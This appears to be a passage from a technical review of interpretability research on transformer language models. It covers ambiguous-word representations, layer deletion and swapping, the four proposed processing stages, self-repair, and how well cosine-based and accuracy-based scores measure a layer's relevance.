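The model doesn't compare whole-sentence vectors when it predicts a token, so a difference in meaning could take up a small part of the hidden state and still determine the prediction. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, one simple and one complex. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about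 5%. Any measure that weights directions by their variance, as similarity does, would mostly reflect the simple feature.

Something similar seems to happen with ambiguous words. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the activity of MLP neurons for words in different sentences, in nine models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Let $S_{\text{word}}$ be the average similarity for the same word with different meanings, such as the two senses of "bank", and $S_{\text{meaning}}$ the average for synonyms. They measured the advantage of shared wording as

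$$R = \frac{S_{\text{word}} - S_{\text{meaning}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}$$

where $S_{\text{both}}$ is the similarity when word and meaning are both the same, and $S_{\text{neither}}$ when both differ. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, but in all the models they tested it stayed above zero at every layer. So the same word with another meaning looked more alike than two synonyms did.

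Ait Hou and Hwa argue that this effect is not simply inherited from the embeddings. Their evidence is weak, because $R$ is already 0.71 to 0.88 for the embeddings alone, and GPT-2's layers mostly reduce it.

They then disabled matched groups of GPT-2's neurons to see which ones affect its predictions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed as follows for 53 ambiguous words:

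| Neurons disabled | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Active for both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The effect for sense A is no larger than the effect of disabling random neurons, so it is not convincing on its own. The effect for sense B is much clearer. The model apparently uses the neurons that strongly distinguish two senses, even though they make up less than 1% of all neurons and contribute little to overall similarity.

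Wording also affects the model's own computation. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, a method that replaces facts by changing a model's weights. The edits changed the most likely next token for 57% of unrelated prompts with similar wording and 49% of those with different wording. This difference suggests that the edited layers process similarly worded prompts in partly the same way, though most of the damage did not depend on shared wording.

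Neither experiment tests the captions on which similarity fails. One could test them by copying the hidden state at "outside" into a run on the caption with "inside", one layer at a time, and then asking the model where the motorcycle is. If the answer changed at a layer where cosine similarity still barely distinguished the two captions, the model would be using a difference that the triplet test misses.

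## Deleting and swapping layers

Removing a layer and measuring how the model's predictions change is a direct way to study what the layer does. Removing one layer from the middle of a network often changes the predictions little. This tests only how much the predictions depend on what the layer adds, so a small change doesn't show that the layer computes nothing new. An abstract representation that earlier layers built can remain in the residual stream after the removal.

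### Skipping one layer, exchanging two

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested decoders with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters by either skipping one layer, so that the hidden state passed unchanged to the next, or running two neighbouring layers in reverse order. They did this at every depth, without retraining the models, and compared the predictions on a million tokens of text from the Pile.

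One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the probability that the altered model gives to it. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the intact model gives "Rome" 80% and "Venice" 20%. If the altered model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.13 bits and "Rome" is still the top prediction. If it gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.48 bits and "Venice" becomes the top prediction.

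The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original top predictions, and models with more layers were more robust. This may be partly because each layer of a deeper model does a smaller share of the computation. GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B are about the same size, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia-1.4B has 24, so skipping a layer in GPT-2 XL removes about half as many parameters as skipping one in Pythia-1.4B. In the middle of the network, swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting a layer, which suggests that the layers' exact order matters less than their presence.

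The first layer was the main exception. Skipping or swapping it made the models' predictions very uncertain, spread over many tokens. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, had already deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B in turn. Only the first was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised the model's perplexity.

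Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. This description fits Pythia especially well, because its attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. But the collapse after deleting the first layer doesn't measure how much information that layer adds, because every later layer was trained on hidden states that include its output and now receives vectors unlike those in training. Belrose and colleagues raise this problem for zeroing parts of a hidden state, and use an average value instead. Replacing the first layer's output with its average would help separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input.

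The near-harmless deletions need similar caution. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7B starts combining the tokens of a split word in its second layer. Most tokens in ordinary text are not the ends of split words, so an average over all tokens could easily hide damage to this process.

### Four proposed stages

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that decoders work in four stages:

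| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combining nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens is strongest; deleting the first layer is disastrous |
| Feature engineering | Building features from context | Word-sense probes improve; the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common; the lens approaches the final prediction |
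| Residual sharpening | Removing what no longer helps the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The evidence for the first stage is that the share of attention going to the five preceding tokens declines with depth. The evidence for the second comes from probes trained to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Their accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then fell. At the same depths, the logit lens showed hardly any movement towards the final prediction, so the features develop well before the prediction forms.

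In the second half of the network, the lens's predictions become more confident, as shown by their falling entropy. MLP neurons called prediction neurons also become more common. Their output raises the scores of a particular set of tokens, such as those ending in "-ing". Suppression neurons lower such scores, and in the last few layers they outnumber the prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues tested the sharpening idea by running a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half made the final predictions more confident than repeating an earlier one did.

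The general order has good support, but dividing the process into four stages is partly a choice. The stages come from averages over many tokens, their boundaries are fuzzy, and several can occur in one layer.

The attention evidence for the first stage is also ambiguous. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that attention to the last five tokens may decline simply because later layers attend to more of the text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested early layers more directly in its *Fact Finding* posts (2023):

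1. Run a long text from the Pile through a model and save the hidden state at one token after each layer.
2. Cut the text down to the last few tokens, run it again, and save the same states.
3. Subtract the average hidden state from both, and calculate their cosine similarity.

If a layer's output depended only on nearby tokens, the similarity would stay at 1 when the rest were cut. With five tokens left, similarity was high in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then levelled off. Even with ten tokens left, it was usually well below 1, so early layers also use some distant context.

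The team also kept only the current token and a start marker, to check whether the current token dominated the early states so much that no cut would matter. Similarity was much lower, even after the first layer, so nearby tokens already had a large effect. When the team kept ten tokens, word pieces and longer words changed very little, while commas, full stops and common words such as "the" changed more. The team suggests that the model has to combine a word piece with its neighbours before it can do much else with it, but can start adding distant information to a full stop at once.

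The experiment supports the idea that early layers emphasize nearby text, but it is weaker evidence about what later layers do. A hidden state accumulates the output of all the layers so far, so its similarity would fall with depth even if every layer added the same amount of distant context.

### Why late layers turn back towards tokens

The fall in word-sense accuracy after the middle layers makes sense because a decoder's unembedding scores individual tokens. In an English text, the final hidden state has to favour "large" over both "big" and the French "grand", not just represent the idea of largeness. Earlier results fit this explanation. In Llama-2-70B, the Chinese word for "flower" overtook the English one only in the last ten layers, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features near the output were specific to one language. So abstraction doesn't keep increasing all the way to the last layer.

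A decoder's final vector favours the next token rather than the current one, so this is not a return to the starting point. The vector can become more similar to the output vocabulary while the current word becomes harder to identify.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* provides causal evidence for the change. The researchers ran Pythia-6.9B on a question about a review's sentiment and saved the hidden state at the point where the model was about to answer. They then patched it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. After a patch in the early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D. After a patch beyond roughly the middle of the network, it answered "positive" or "negative", neither of which was an option. The hidden state in these later layers apparently already determined the kind of word the model would produce, and the remaining layers could no longer change it.

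The same study used the tuned lens to follow ordinary predictions through the layers. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third at the final layer, and later layers changed roughly 80% of these early predictions. The researchers call the early predictions guesses, but a lens trained to match the final output should predict frequent tokens whenever a hidden state contains little information about the next word, whether or not the model is guessing.

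### When deletion seems harmless

A layer can contribute a lot to a prediction and still be dispensable. Suppose three layers each add 2 points to the score for "Rome", while "Venice" has 3 points in total, so "Rome" wins 6 to 3. Deleting any one of the three layers removes a third of the score for "Rome", but "Rome" still wins 4 to 3. Lad and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their results, because the residual stream lets many shallow paths through the network support the same prediction.

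In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to create backups. They also found late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading token. When an earlier deletion reduces that score, these MLPs may lower it less, which offsets part of the damage.

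Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after disabling single attention heads in several model families. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. One cause is the rescaling before the unembedding, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a component can make the state smaller, and the division then enlarges what remains. A component can therefore make a large contribution even if deleting it changes the output only slightly.

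The choice of task matters at least as much. Most words in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, so rare but demanding steps have little effect on an average over a million words. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on the same exam questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the given answers, only the first few layers seemed important. When the models had to write out their answers, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops in performance.

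Small errors can add up over a long answer. If each token independently had a 95% chance of staying the same, only 0.6% of hundred-token answers would remain unchanged. Many changes would be harmless, but a single wrong number can ruin a calculation.

Accumulated errors are only part of the explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting certain layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still made it much less accurate. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sharply increased the number of unbalanced brackets in its code. Most deletions had little effect on the quality of summaries. These layers seem to perform specific operations that ordinary text rarely requires.

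*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Removing the most critical layers lowered accuracy by 60–80% on mathematics but by at most 10–30% on trivia questions.

In another experiment, *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) gave all the middle layers the same input and averaged their outputs, so that none of these layers could build on another. Performance declined gradually on most benchmarks, but much more severely on mathematical word problems. Much everyday prediction apparently doesn't require a long sequence of steps through the middle layers, but mathematics does.

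Deleting every layer, one at a time, can still miss effects that layers produce jointly. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) isolates effects that appear only when several neighbouring layers are present together, and finds that they grow stronger during pretraining.

### Measuring a layer's relevance

Deleting every layer in turn and running a benchmark each time is slow. Many researchers instead compare the hidden state before and after a layer, and treat the layer as unimportant if the two point in nearly the same direction:

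$$\text{relevance}_l = 1 - \cos(h^{l-1}, h^{l})$$

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that this score can be arbitrarily small for a layer whose removal reduces accuracy from 100% to zero. For example, if a layer changes the hidden state from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1), its score is only 0.00005. But if a later layer multiplies the second number by 1,000, the 0.1 becomes 100 and dominates the result.

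Something similar seems to happen in OLMo, an open research model. Its layer 16 has a low cosine-based score, yet removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across the middle layers of three models, the correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy after its removal was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A score that perfectly predicted the change would give a correlation close to −1. The study also reports that cosine similarity gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. An exact match among 28 layers is a demanding standard, but the score did only slightly better than random ranking, which would be wrong 96.4% of the time.

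Hinostroza and colleagues propose measuring the loss of accuracy itself. If $A$ is the full model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of random answers, then for models that stay above chance

$$\text{relevance}_l = 1 - \frac{A_{-l} - r}{A - r}$$

A layer scores 0.5 if removing it lowers accuracy from 65% to 45% when guessing would give 25%. By this measure, a layer's relevance depends heavily on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and 1% on a programming one. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on mathematics by about 25% and lowered it on programming by 6%.

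This is a better guide to which layers a given task needs, but it still relies on deleting layers, so redundancy and self-repair can hide a layer's contribution. Hinostroza and colleagues also found that a layer's relevance changes once other layers are gone. The choice of input matters too, because a layer that one problem can do without may be essential to another. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searched for a separate sequence of layers for each problem and, for 71.9% of the problems the full model had solved, found a shorter sequence that also worked.

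### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues asked whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones. Working mainly with the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and mathematical word problems, they skipped one layer and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. If layer $l$ adds the vector $c_l$ in the normal run and $\bar{c}_l$ in the altered one, the relative change is

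$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected them much less, yet it still changed the model's predictions about as much. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier positions, skipping most of the second-half layers had almost no effect on later tokens. They conclude that these layers refine the prediction for the current token and produce little that the model reuses.

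Some of this decline is built into the architecture. Attention can read an earlier position's state only from the layer below, so the last layer's output at one token can never influence another position in a fixed text, and a layer near the top has few chances to do so. We would therefore expect a gradual decline, but not the sharp drop near the middle.

"Refining" may also understate what late layers do. If deleting layer 23 of 28 makes a model fail to track brackets, that layer contributes something specific to predicting the next token, even if no other layer reuses it.

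Csordás and colleagues then tested whether harder problems use more layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens, and found that the average did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of facts a question required. This average has the same weakness as the expected layer in the BERT studies, since a single crucial late step may barely change it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that function words become predictable earlier than nouns and verbs, and that the first token of a longer factual answer takes more layers than the rest. These findings can both be true, because Csordás and colleagues measured which layers have an effect, while the other paper measured when an answer becomes readable.

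Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the layer where a model switches from computing features to refining its prediction, and found that this layer comes at a similar fraction of the network's depth in models of different sizes. But its location depends on how it is measured. For the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B on mathematical word problems, the direction of the layers' additions put the switch at layer 30, the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output put it at layer 40, and the overlap between the top five tokens of those two outputs put it at layer 45. For one small model, the KL measure gave layer 20 on one dataset and layer 1 on another. These measures support a change in the second half of the network, but they don't give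 a precise estimate of how many layers are surplus.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. Qwen3-32B uses all its layers, and they seem to work mostly independently until about layer 40 of 64, where the model starts to combine information from earlier tokens.

Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which they take to mean that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports similar spreading in small transformers trained on artificial data, provided they have enough layers for the task. But a match at the same relative depth shows only that the two models do similar things in a similar order. The larger model could also compute additional features at every depth, which would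 add prediction error without changing which layers match best.
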